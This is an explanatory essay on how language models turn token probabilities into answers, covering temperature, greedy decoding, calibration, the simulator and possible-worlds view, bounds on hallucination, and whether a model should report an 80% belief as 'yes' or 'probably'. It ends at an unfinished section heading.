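# Do language models sample from possible worlds or give their best answer? Probabilities, temperature and decoding

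## How does a language model get from probabilities to an answer?

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and computes the probability of each possible continuation. A separate procedure then uses these probabilities to pick the words that a user sees. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way.

Suppose someone asks a language model whether a claim is true, and the model gives the claim a probability of 80%. It could reply "yes" in 80% of conversations and "no" in the other 20%, or "yes" every time, or "probably" every time. "Probably" is usually the most useful reply to the person asking, but how the model replies depends on what its probabilities describe and on the procedure that turns them into words.

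### From tokens to probabilities

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of DEEPSEEK, which a model reads as D, EEP, SEE and K. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the word contains, it returned "2" or "3" in ten separate trials, although the correct answer is 1. The prompt, the text the user supplies, was the same each time, but the reply varied.

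At each position in a text, the model's neural network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be negative and don't add up to a fixed total, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to 7.49, so the probabilities are about 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding 10 to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

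Decoding is any procedure that turns the model's next-token distributions into text. The most direct kind is sampling, which Jurafsky and Martin trace back to Claude Shannon in 1948. The procedure draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "all" comes up 44% of the time. It then appends the token to the text, computes a new distribution for the next position, and repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end.

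Because each step conditions on everything before it, the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities. Suppose the prompt is "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" and the model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.9, then gives "Darwin" 0.98 after "Charles". The answer "Charles Darwin" has probability 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.88. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each have a combined probability of roughly 0.00003, so a long, sensible reply can have a tiny probability. Because these products get so small, programmers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities ("logprobs") instead.

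The product is the probability of one exact string, but many strings can give the same answer, which matters for the 80% question. "Darwin" and "It was Charles Darwin" are also correct. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) uses the example of a coin toss, where a model may put some of its probability on "heads" and some on "the coin landed on heads". Getting the probability of the answer means adding the two. That is easy here, but it is much less clear what to do with a string like "probably heads".

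### What next-token training produces

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token of existing text, usually a very large amount of text from the web. Developers call this stage pretraining. At each position, the model outputs a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, so the loss is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows large as the probability approaches 0. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss over the data, which is called the cross-entropy loss.

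The average loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. Suppose that the text contains the same question 100 times, followed by "yes" 80 times and "no" 20 times. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit (taking logarithms to base 2). A model that gives "yes" 0.99 has a higher average loss, about 1.34 bits, because its loss on each of the 20 "no" cases is more than 6 bits. The minimum is 0.72 bits, when the model gives "yes" 0.8. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss at the first "no".

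More generally, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) sets out, the cross-entropy loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data's distribution and the model's. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. The constant depends only on the data, so training can reduce only the divergence, and the best possible model reproduces the frequencies in the data.

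*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines a strictly proper scoring rule as one that gives a forecaster the best expected score only for reporting the true distribution. The logarithmic loss and the Brier score, which uses squared errors, are both strictly proper. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that one can train language models token by token on the Brier score and that the optimum is the same as for the logarithmic loss, with every next-token distribution matching the data's. Plain accuracy is not strictly proper, because it counts only whether the top guess was right, so a forecaster who is 80% sure has no reason to report 80%.

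An ideal base model is therefore a distribution over text and does not by itself select an answer. Wagner and Abend distinguish distribution estimation, which means recovering how often each output occurs, from response prediction, which means returning one output for a given input, ideally the correct one. Adding a decision function, a rule that picks one output from a distribution, turns an estimator into a predictor. Next-token training produces the estimator but does not determine the decision function, which in a language model is the decoding method.

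The 80% in the example above may also have little to do with how likely the claim is to be true. It comes from a text distribution, meaning how often each continuation would follow the prompt in text like the training data. In this case, 80% of those texts continue with "yes".

Real base models only approximate the ideal, because a perfect match would take a prohibitive amount of training data, as Kalai and colleagues note. My 100 repetitions of one question are also unrealistic. Most long prompts have never appeared before, so the model has to generalise from similar text.

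### Temperature and greedy decoding

Most systems let the developer, and sometimes the user, reshape the distribution before drawing from it. The usual control is temperature, a number T that divides every logit before the softmax. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability becomes:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the formula is the ordinary softmax. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) treated this as the normal setting, with higher values giving a "softer" distribution. For example, three tokens, A, B and C, might have logits 2, 1 and 0.

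| Temperature | A (logit 2) | B (logit 1) | C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Rounding keeps some rows from summing to exactly 1. Temperature changes the ratios between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. A's logit exceeds B's by 1, so at T = 1 A is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as B. Halving the temperature doubles the gap between the scaled logits, which squares the ratio to about 7.4. Doubling the temperature reduces the ratio to its square root, about 1.6. At very high temperatures, all the ratios approach 1 and the model draws almost uniformly from its vocabulary, including tokens that make no sense.

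As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1. The limit is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Because the formula divides by T, software that offers a temperature of 0 generally skips it and picks the token with the largest logit. Jurafsky and Martin point out that greedy decoding is deterministic, so the same model with the same context always yields the same string. It is called greedy because it chooses each token without considering what could follow, so the resulting text may not be the most probable text overall. Beam search tries to get closer to the most probable text by keeping several partial texts at once. Other methods, including nucleus sampling, still draw at random but first discard the least probable tokens.

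This explains two of the three replies to the opening question. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2 as its next token, sampling at T = 1 produces "yes" in 80% of replies. The share rises to about 94% at T = 0.5 and falls to about 67% at T = 2, while greedy decoding produces "yes" every time. Changing the temperature cannot make the model reliably reply "probably", because temperature does not change the ranking of tokens and the model would already have to rank "probably" above "yes" and "no".

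### Entropy and calibration

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of the negative logarithms of the outcomes' probabilities, with each weighted by that outcome's probability. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. For the three tokens above, entropy rises from about 0.64 bits at T = 0.5 to 1.20 at T = 1 and 1.47 at T = 2, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three outcomes.

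An 80/20 split has an entropy of 0.72 bits, which is also the lowest loss any model could reach on the question with 80 yeses and 20 noes. The two match because the constant left over in the cross-entropy loss is the entropy of the data, the part of the text that stays unpredictable however good the model is.

Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the forecast events happen. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she forecasts an 80% chance of rain, and likewise for her other forecasts. A forecaster can be calibrated without being well informed. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

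Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining should push a model towards calibration, at least in a modest sense. They take all the texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, and imagine multiplying those probabilities by a common factor and then rescaling so that everything sums to 1 again. If the model's total probability for that group were higher than the group's share of the training distribution, a factor slightly below 1 would lower the loss, and if it were lower, a factor slightly above 1 would. So once training has reached a point where no small change lowers the loss, the model's total must match the group's share. The argument requires a network flexible enough to make that adjustment, which seems a safe assumption for large models. However, it covers only one threshold at a time, and it establishes only agreement with the training text. Where that text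 is wrong or lopsided, a model can match it closely and still give false claims high probabilities.

Calibration over single tokens also doesn't guarantee good behaviour over long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) proposes checking this by comparing the entropy of the model's own output with its average loss on real text, which are equal for a perfect model. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) proves that even a model very close to the true distribution can, in the worst case, have a mismatch that grows without limit as its output gets longer. This need not describe any particular model, but it gives some reason to doubt that plain sampling from a good base model will produce good long text.

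### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Most people who use a chatbot are talking to an instruction-tuned model. Developers make one by training a base model further on narrower material (fine-tuning) until it does what users ask. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the material consists of instructions paired with good responses. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, so the model learns to match a distribution of helpful responses rather than web text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and training then shifts the language model towards outputs that the second model scores highly.

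Both kinds of model use tokens, logits and softmax, and temperature affects both in the same way, but training has made their probabilities track different things. Wagner and Abend observe that RLHF rewards individual outputs, never a distribution, so a model would maximise its reward by placing all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Developers limit this with a KL penalty, which grows as the tuned model's distribution moves away from the original model's. Without the penalty, if raters liked one answer to the 80% question slightly better than any other, whether "yes" or "probably", training would drive its probability towards 100%, however many of the original texts said "no".

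## In what sense does a base model sample from possible worlds?

Given the same opening line ten times, a base model sampled at a temperature of 1 will usually write ten quite different texts. One way to understand this is that the opening line leaves most of the situation open, and each sample fills in the rest differently. The pseudonymous researcher janus developed this idea in 2022 while working at Conjecture, an AI safety company. In Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus describes a prompt to davinci, the base version of OpenAI's GPT-3, as "a window into possible worlds". These are the worlds consistent with the words so far, and each sample unrolls a different one. (The same post argues that text-davinci-002, a tuned successor, no longer works this way.)

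If the prompt is "When I got home, the front door was open," one sample might describe a burglary and another a flatmate who forgot to close it. They differ about what happens next because they differ about what happened before the narrator arrived. According to janus, sampling a future also implicitly picks a past and a present, because it settles facts that the prompt left open.

janus calls the model a simulator and the characters in its texts simulacra. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, take up these terms and define the simulator as the base model together with the sampling procedure and a user interface. A simulacrum can appear to have beliefs and goals, in the way that a character in a novel does, but they argue that the simulator has none. If a base model writes a confident defence of astrology, that is evidence about the character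 it is writing and very little evidence about any opinion of the model's.

### A mixture of authors

The idea has an exact mathematical form. Let w stand for whatever the prompt leaves open about the source of the text, such as who is writing, in what genre, and what the facts are. Then:

p(text | prompt) = Σ_w p(w | prompt) × p(text | prompt, w)

The first factor is the probability of a particular w given the prompt, and the second is the probability that this w would lead to this text. The sum runs over every possible w. Statisticians call such a distribution a mixture, and call w a hidden, or latent, variable because it never directly appears in the text.

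For example, suppose that only two kinds of author answer the prompt "Do people use only 10% of their brains?" Neuroscientists write 60% of the answers and begin with "No" 95% of the time. Self-help authors write the other 40% and begin with "Yes" 90% of the time. An ideal base model gives "No" a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.61, and "Yes" the remaining 0.39.

After the model samples its first token, each author's probability becomes proportional, by Bayes' rule, to their previous probability times the probability that they would have written that token. Suppose also that 70% of self-help authors and 1% of neuroscientists go on to recommend exercises for unlocking the rest of the brain, and that these percentages are the same whatever the first word is.

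| | Before the answer | After "No" | After "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientist | 60% | 93% | 8% |
| Self-help author | 40% | 7% | 92% |
| Text recommends exercises | 29% | 6% | 65% |

So one random draw largely determines which author the rest of the text follows. If the first word is "Yes" and the exercises then appear, the probability of a self-help author rises to 99.9%, and the rest will read like self-help. Sampling can therefore produce coherent texts that contradict one another.

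The example also shows that the 61% can have little to do with anyone's confidence. Both kinds of author are nearly sure of their answers, and most of the model's uncertainty is about which kind is writing. A longer prompt can remove that uncertainty. If the question appears under a neurology textbook's heading and the probability that the author is a neuroscientist rises to 99%, the probability of "No" rises to 94%, although the heading adds no facts about brains.

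Wagner and Abend use a formula of the same form in which the hidden variable is how the writer chooses what to say, for instance by reporting an outcome or guessing at one. Two writers with the same beliefs about a coin can therefore produce different distributions of text.

In the training data, a person wrote "Yes", so the word was evidence about that person. When the model generates text, it conditions on "Yes" in exactly the same way, even though a random number generator selected the word. A false statement that comes up by chance therefore raises the probability of an author who makes false statements, and more of them may follow.

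### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this late commitment with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A human player is supposed to pick an object at the start. A chatbot told to think of an object without naming it has nowhere to store one, because it can't write the object in the text. It generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, and each answer narrows the set of objects that still fit.

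They propose a simple test for any interface that can regenerate a reply. The human gives up and asks what the object was, and the chatbot names something consistent with all its answers, perhaps a hamster. The human then regenerates that reply. Sometimes the new reply names a different object that also fits every answer, such as a goldfish. This could not happen if the chatbot had fixed on a hamster at the beginning.

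The test is informative only when the object changes. With greedy decoding, the same transcript always leads to the same object, even if nothing had settled it earlier. Shanahan and colleagues also note that the behaviour is easy to change by having the chatbot record an object in a monologue hidden from the user. Models that write private reasoning before they reply can do this if the reasoning stays in the context for the rest of the game.

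They draw the same conclusion about characters. They think the model is more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor who has studied a part in advance, which is what the word "role-play" suggests. At any point in a conversation, the model has a distribution over the characters who could be speaking, and each new line narrows it. They call this distribution a superposition, a term from quantum mechanics, and say that sampling a token collapses it. This is only an analogy, since the mixture formula uses only ordinary probability.

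### Prompting as conditioning

An author's words depend on the author's surroundings, so w has to include more than a personality. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue that simulating a single writer would not be enough to predict text well, at least for very capable models. They treat a language model as a predictor of the world as it appears through a "camera", which is the whole process that turns events into training data. People write about what happened, some of the writing reaches the internet, and developers scrape it, filter it and split it into tokens. They expect a model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings in some detail and distant parts of the world more coarsely, because those improve its predictions less.

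On this view, a prompt is a piece of camera output. Prompting a model means conditioning on that output having appeared in the data, so the model has to infer which states of the world would most likely have produced it. It can also infer earlier events from later ones. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday.

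The same prompt can lead models to infer different worlds, depending on what they have already learned. One of their examples is a report that Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake.

These worlds exist only in the model's expectations. Hubinger and colleagues say explicitly that they do not mean the branching universes of some interpretations of quantum mechanics. Most of the facts that differ between these worlds are already settled in reality. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in the autumn. DeepSeek-V3 is an instruction-tuned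 model, but its replies look just like samples from three worlds in which Kalai was born on different days.

A prompt also conditions the model only on text, never directly on facts. Putting "New York Times" above an article does not establish that the newspaper published it, because parodies and school exercises carry the same heading. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training on web addresses along with the text would help, although an address is also text and could be wrong or faked. Likewise, adding a promise of a true and accurate answer to the prompt conditions the model only on the promise, which also appears in plenty of inaccurate texts.

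### Does the model really represent worlds?

The mixture formula is the law of total probability, which holds for any distribution and any choice of hidden variable, so it isn't evidence that a neural network contains anything like a list of worlds. Real texts had authors in real situations, so a model that matches the data perfectly must make the same predictions as correct inference about those authors, but it could compute them in a quite different way.

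Hubinger and colleagues list several rival descriptions of what a language model might be doing internally, including running a loose collection of heuristics. They think it is plausible that current models are predictive models of the world, but they don't claim to have established it. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether simulacra are explicitly represented inside the model. Their twenty-questions test could not settle this because it examines only the model's replies.

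Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments, by Kadavath and others, in which a model's internal activations carried signals about how accurate its statements were and how uncertain it was. So a network can hold information about truth that does not appear in the text it samples. This falls well short of a probability for each possible world, but it is some evidence against the idea that a model tracks only which words tend to follow which.

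For most purposes, it is probably safest to treat the possible-worlds picture as a description of the model's behaviour. It predicts that each sample will be internally consistent, that different samples will contradict each other, and that extra context will make samples vary less. It does not imply that the sampled worlds resemble the real one.

### Likely text and likely truth

The worlds most likely to have produced a text are not necessarily the ones most likely to be true. One reason is reporting bias, people's tendency to mention what is unusual and leave out what is obvious. Wagner and Abend cite a 2021 study by Paik and colleagues which found that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green. This is presumably because people seldom mention a banana's colour when it is yellow.

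The effect can be strong. Suppose 90% of bananas are yellow and 10% are green, and that writers always report the colour correctly but mention it for only one in a hundred yellow bananas and one in five green ones. Then 0.9% of all bananas appear in text as yellow and 2% as green, so 69% of the bananas whose colour is mentioned are green. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would complete "The colour of the banana was" with "green" more than two-thirds of the time.

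Wagner and Abend work out when text frequencies would match event frequencies. If a writer has seen how a coin landed and always reports it faithfully, the probability of reading "heads" equals the probability of heads. The match fails if writers skip outcomes that seem obvious, deceive readers, or misperceive what happened. It can also fail because the text was never a report, as when a base model correctly predicts that a ghost story will continue with a ghost.

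A model can also pick up widespread errors from its training data. Other researchers call these false claims "imitative falsehoods", a term Kalai and Vempala mention in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Text also goes out of date. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, which names France, the 2018 winners, as the current champions. They compare it to a knowledgeable person speaking from the standpoint of 2018.

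Sometimes it isn't clear what the right distribution would be. When janus asked davinci for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model gave fairly even probabilities, slightly favoring 42. That preference is a flaw if the model should give every number the same probability. But the prompt didn't say how the speaker had chosen the number, and people are probably poor random number generators, as the Conjecture post notes. The preference disappeared when the prompt attributed the number to a die.

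### Why a calibrated model produces false facts

All of these problems come from text that is wrong, selective, fictional or old, but Kalai and Vempala prove that a good predictor trained on perfect text would still generate some false statements. They consider statements like "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". Such facts are arbitrary, in that no rule lets anyone work out the ones they have not been told. A good predictor of text should assign some probability to sentences about lunches that were not in its training text. If it generates such a sentence, the sentence will almost certainly be false.

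How often this should happen depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 reports of lunches, and 200 of them describe a lunch that no other report mentions. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the share of these one-off reports, here 20%, to estimate how often the next report will describe a lunch not yet in the corpus. A calibrated model should therefore put at least about 20% of its probability on unseen lunches. It can't distinguish the unseen lunches that took place from the far larger number that didn't, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

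Kalai and Vempala call the share of one-off facts the monofact rate. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data, their simplest bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and a hallucination is a false generated statement of the relevant kind. Miscalibration is measured by grouping facts to which the model gives similar probabilities and comparing each group's total probability with its share of real text. Different wordings of the same fact count together. With a million documents, a monofact rate of 20%, miscalibration of 2% and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the bound is about 17%.

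The proof makes the idealised assumptions that each document contains at most one such fact, all the training documents are true, and the model generates text without a prompt. Its most important assumption is regularity, meaning that after training every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala relax this assumption in other versions of the theorem. If people's lunches are predictable, a model can learn the pattern and may invent fewer lunches.

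The ratio term can also matter. A birthday has only 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes the term 300/364, or about 0.82, so at the 99% level this version of the bound establishes almost nothing about birthdays.

Despite their title, Kalai and Vempala say that the result does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that only repeated its training facts would never hallucinate in this setting, but it would be miscalibrated. In the example above, it would give 100% of its probability to lunches that make up only 80% of future reports, and this miscalibration would reduce the bound to zero. Further training can likewise give up some calibration for accuracy. The theorem also gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. Kalai and Vempala expect most published articles to appear in several places online, so they think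 invented references must have some other cause, such as a model's limited capacity.

Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to prompts and to the reply "I don't know". They compare generating text with the easier task of deciding whether a statement is valid. Any language model can do this second task, if imperfectly, by accepting statements whose probability is above a threshold. They prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its misclassification rate on an equal mix of true statements and random errors, minus a term for miscalibration and the ratio of valid statements to errors. That ratio is no longer multiplied by 300, so the result does apply to birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Always replying "I don't know" would avoid every error, but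 a model that did so would match the training text very poorly.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the hallucination rate changes with the monofact rate. They built simple models that predict each item in a sequence from the one before it, and trained each on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied the monofact rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often records repeated. As it increased, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the hallucination rate could stay so far below the monofact rate without violating the bound.

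They also fine-tuned larger language models on short biographies and deliberately made some of them less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. Repetition makes a model overconfident about facts it has seen, which leaves less probability for unseen statements, most of which are false. These results call into question the usual practice of removing duplicates from training data.

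## If a model thinks a claim is 80% likely, what should it say?

Text frequencies can differ from the truth, as they did for the green bananas. To set that problem aside, suppose the model's 80% is a good event probability, meaning that four in five of the claims it rates 80% likely are true. A user then asks whether one of these claims is true.

### The argument for "probably"

When a user asks "Is X true?", an assistant is supposed to give its best answer rather than a random draw from the replies people might give. If the evidence supports X at 80%, the best short reply is that X is probably true. The evidence is the same in every conversation, so the assistant should say "probably" every time. If it instead sampled "yes" or "no" with 80/20 odds, it would tell one user in five "no" at random.

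Lowering the temperature makes the model answer "yes" every time, which removes the occasional "no" but hides the uncertainty. A weak model might answer this way even if its developers wanted it to say "probably". The argument has exceptions, such as requests for story ideas, where users may want varied answers.

We can check the argument by comparing the three policies' Brier scores. A reply's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability it expresses and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. A plain "yes" counts as 100% and a plain "no" as 0%.

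| Policy | Right answers | Expected Brier score | Brier score for any p of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample "yes" or "no" | 68% | 0.32 | 2p(1 − p) |
| Always "yes" | 80% | 0.20 | 1 − p |
| Always "80%" | 80%, if read as "yes" | 0.16 | p(1 − p) |

A sampled answer is right if it is "yes" and the claim is true (probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or if it is "no" and the claim is false (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). A reply of "80%" scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false, for a weighted average of 0.16.

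If the true probability is p and the model reports q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the claim's own uncertainty, so the model can't reduce it by changing its report. The second is the penalty for misreporting. When p is 0.8, saying "yes" adds 0.04 and saying "no" adds 0.64. A model that samples its answer says "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, which adds 0.16 on average. For any p, sampling has twice the expected score of reporting p.

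"Yes" and "probably" score the same on accuracy, so the advantage of "probably" depends on what people do with the reply. Suppose the claim is that a lift can carry a piano. Someone settling a small bet can reasonably act on 80%, but someone about to load the piano probably shouldn't. Saying "80%" lets each of them decide whether that is likely enough, which a plain "yes" does not.

A model that says "80%" gives the user the number in one reply. If the model sampled its answer instead, the user could in principle estimate the number by asking the question many times in separate conversations and counting how often the model asserts the claim. After 100 replies, the estimate would typically be off by about four percentage points.

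### Probability matching

People sometimes behave like the sampling policy. In a typical experiment, one of two lights comes on in each round, the left one 80% of the time and the right one 20%, in random order. Participants guess which will come on next. They would be right 80% of the time if they always guessed left, but many guess left in only about 80% of rounds, which lowers their accuracy to about 68%. Psychologists call this probability matching.

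Wagner and Abend mention probability matching as an exception to their account of rational prediction, noting that people tend to add randomness to their choices even when the task is to predict. They cite Vulkan (2000) and Shanks and colleagues (2002). One plausible explanation is that participants are looking for a pattern in the lights. If there were one, switching between guesses could be right more than 80% of the time.

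A base model sampled at a temperature of 1 also matches probabilities, because it reproduces the frequencies of its training text. This works for imitating text but makes its answers to questions less accurate.

### Three tasks and three ideal distributions

Wagner and Abend argue in a position paper that the probabilities a language model should have depend on what the model is for. People use language models to complete text, answer questions, and estimate how likely events are. A perfect model would have a different output distribution for each use.

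Wagner and Abend's main example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time, but 70% of the texts that describe a toss of this coin say "heads", because writers like the word. A model completing such a text should say "heads" 70% of the time. If a user asks the model to guess the next toss, it should say "heads" every time, because that guess is most likely to be right. If the user asks for the coin's bias, it should say 60%. The preference for heads is realistic, and they cite Gupta and colleagues (2025), who found that models generally lean towards heads even when the prompt describes the coin as fair.

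Researchers can easily confuse these tasks because the prompts look similar. When a model is given "The keys to the cabinet" to continue, its probability for "are" should match how often "are" comes next in real text. If a user quotes the same words and asks which word is most likely to follow, the model should say "are" almost every time. Hu and Levy (2023) assumed that a perfect model would give identical probabilities in both cases, and they found a gap, but Wagner and Abend think the probabilities should differ.

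Wagner and Abend also use the question "When was Mark Bils born?" One model might reply "March 22, 1958", and another might give the same date but add that it isn't sure. The second model is less confident, but if neither has a better guess, both should give that date every time. So how often a model gives a date is a poor guide to how likely the date is to be right. Wagner and Abend conclude that much of the overconfidence other researchers report in token probabilities reflects a category error, because a good predictor's output frequencies shouldn't be expected to equal its chance of being correct. This seems right as an account of the ideal, but it doesn't help someone who needs a confidence score and has only the token probabilities.

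They extend the argument from one writer to a population. In a 2022 survey of American adults, about 80% said the Earth is round, 10% said it is flat, and 10% weren't sure. A model that sampled from these opinions would confidently tell about one user in ten that the Earth is flat. It could instead tell every user how opinion is divided, which would convey the same information without asserting anything false. But a user who asks about the Earth's shape probably isn't asking for a survey, and a model that has learned the scientific evidence shouldn't give a flat Earth a 10% chance just because 10% of people believe in it.

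The share of people who hold a view can also understate how likely the view is to be true. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Real writers copy one another and share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely independent. No general formula converts the share of texts that say "yes" into the probability that "yes" is correct.

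### Predicting a toss that nobody saw

Besides writers who faithfully report what they saw, Wagner and Abend consider writers who have not seen the toss and have to predict it. Two conditions then have to hold together for the probability of reading "heads" to equal the coin's probability of heads:

- The writers' beliefs are correct, so they think that this coin has a 60% chance of heads.
- The writers choose their guesses at random in proportion to those beliefs, guessing heads 60% of the time.

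The second condition is probability matching, which Wagner and Abend call "faithful reporting". A writer who wants to be right has no reason to do it and will guess heads every time. If all writers guess heads, the text contains only these best guesses, and a base model that learns it perfectly will give "heads" a probability of 100%, even without instruction tuning.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. If some writers always guess the likelier side and others match probabilities, between 60% and 100% of their guesses will be "heads". With 70% of writers in the first group and 30% in the second, the share is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 88%. Someone who saw only the 88% could not work back to 60%, because a coin that lands heads 88% of the time would produce the same text if all the writers matched probabilities. Wrong beliefs also change the share. If all the writers thought the coin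 was fair and matched probabilities, half their guesses would be "heads".

Wagner and Abend also point out that asking for a prediction, or including examples of confident answers, makes it more likely that the next words come from someone trying to be right. Fine-tuning can shift the model in the same direction.

### Stating the probability

Wagner and Abend propose asking the model for the probability itself. They call this second-order prediction, because the model's output is a distribution over outcomes instead of one outcome. The output might be a set of numbers, such as "60% heads, 40% tails", or a phrase such as "probably heads".

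A model can be accurate and express doubt at the same time if its task is to report a probability. Suppose it believes a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. If it has to guess the toss, it scores best by saying "heads" and leaving out the 60%. If it has to report the chance, the most accurate reply is "60%". It can give that reply in every conversation, so its response distribution has no spread, but the reply still expresses uncertainty about the coin. Similarly, a model that always says "probably" about an 80% claim puts all of its response probability on one answer without claiming to be certain.

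The model's belief still has to be right, because asking for a probability doesn't correct it. A model that wrongly believes the coin is fair will report 50%. Training also has to encourage the model to report its belief accurately, and a reward based only on whether the answer is right doesn't do that.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a model most for choosing the likeliest answer and stating its true probability. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives an answer and a numerical confidence, and the reward combines a point for a correct answer with a Brier score for the confidence. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 for correctness minus the squared error of the confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, which gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². For the 80% claim, "yes, 80%" scores 0.64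 on average and "yes, 100%" scores 0.60. "No, 20%" also states the true probability of its answer, but scores only 0.04 because that answer is unlikely to be right.

Second-order prediction has drawbacks. Softmax guarantees that token probabilities add up to 100%, but someone has to check that stated probabilities do. Words are less precise than numbers, since "probably" could mean 60% or 90%. Listing alternatives with a probability for each is also impractical when the output is a whole story. Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated. They see this as a limitation of current models that more training can fix, whereas removing a preference for heads from token probabilities would mean changing the training data or the loss. That is a good reason to prefer second-order prediction as a goal. Only testing can show whether a particular model's stated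 probabilities or its token probabilities are closer to the truth.

### The case for using token probabilities

Many researchers treat token probabilities as event probabilities, in some settings with good reason. The strongest case is probably a base model taking a multiple-choice exam. Each option is a single letter, so the model's probability is not split between different wordings of the same answer. In training text, the letter printed after an exam question comes from an answer key rather than someone's guess, so it is nearly always correct and there is little reporting bias.

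Suppose the model then gets a new question, and what it has learned leaves both B and C plausible. It minimises its expected loss by giving each letter the probability that it is correct. The text probability and the event probability are the same here because the text the model predicts is the correct answer. This is Wagner and Abend's case of a faithfully reported outcome, in which they agree that the two probabilities match.

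There is also some evidence that token probabilities work as a measure of confidence. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which shows that the base model was well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities for the letters A to D closely matched how often those letters were correct. Token probabilities are also more precise than a word like "probably", and the model doesn't need to have learned how to describe its own uncertainty.

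The argument is weaker without an answer key, because the text that follows an ordinary question on the web may be a joke, a guess or a popular mistake. Instructing a model to give its best answer turns the task into prediction, where the ideal probability of the best answer is 100%, however doubtful that answer is. Even when the token probability is exactly right, a chatbot user sees only the words. A developer who trusts the probability completely could still want the reply to say "probably", or could have software print the probability beside the answer.

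### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

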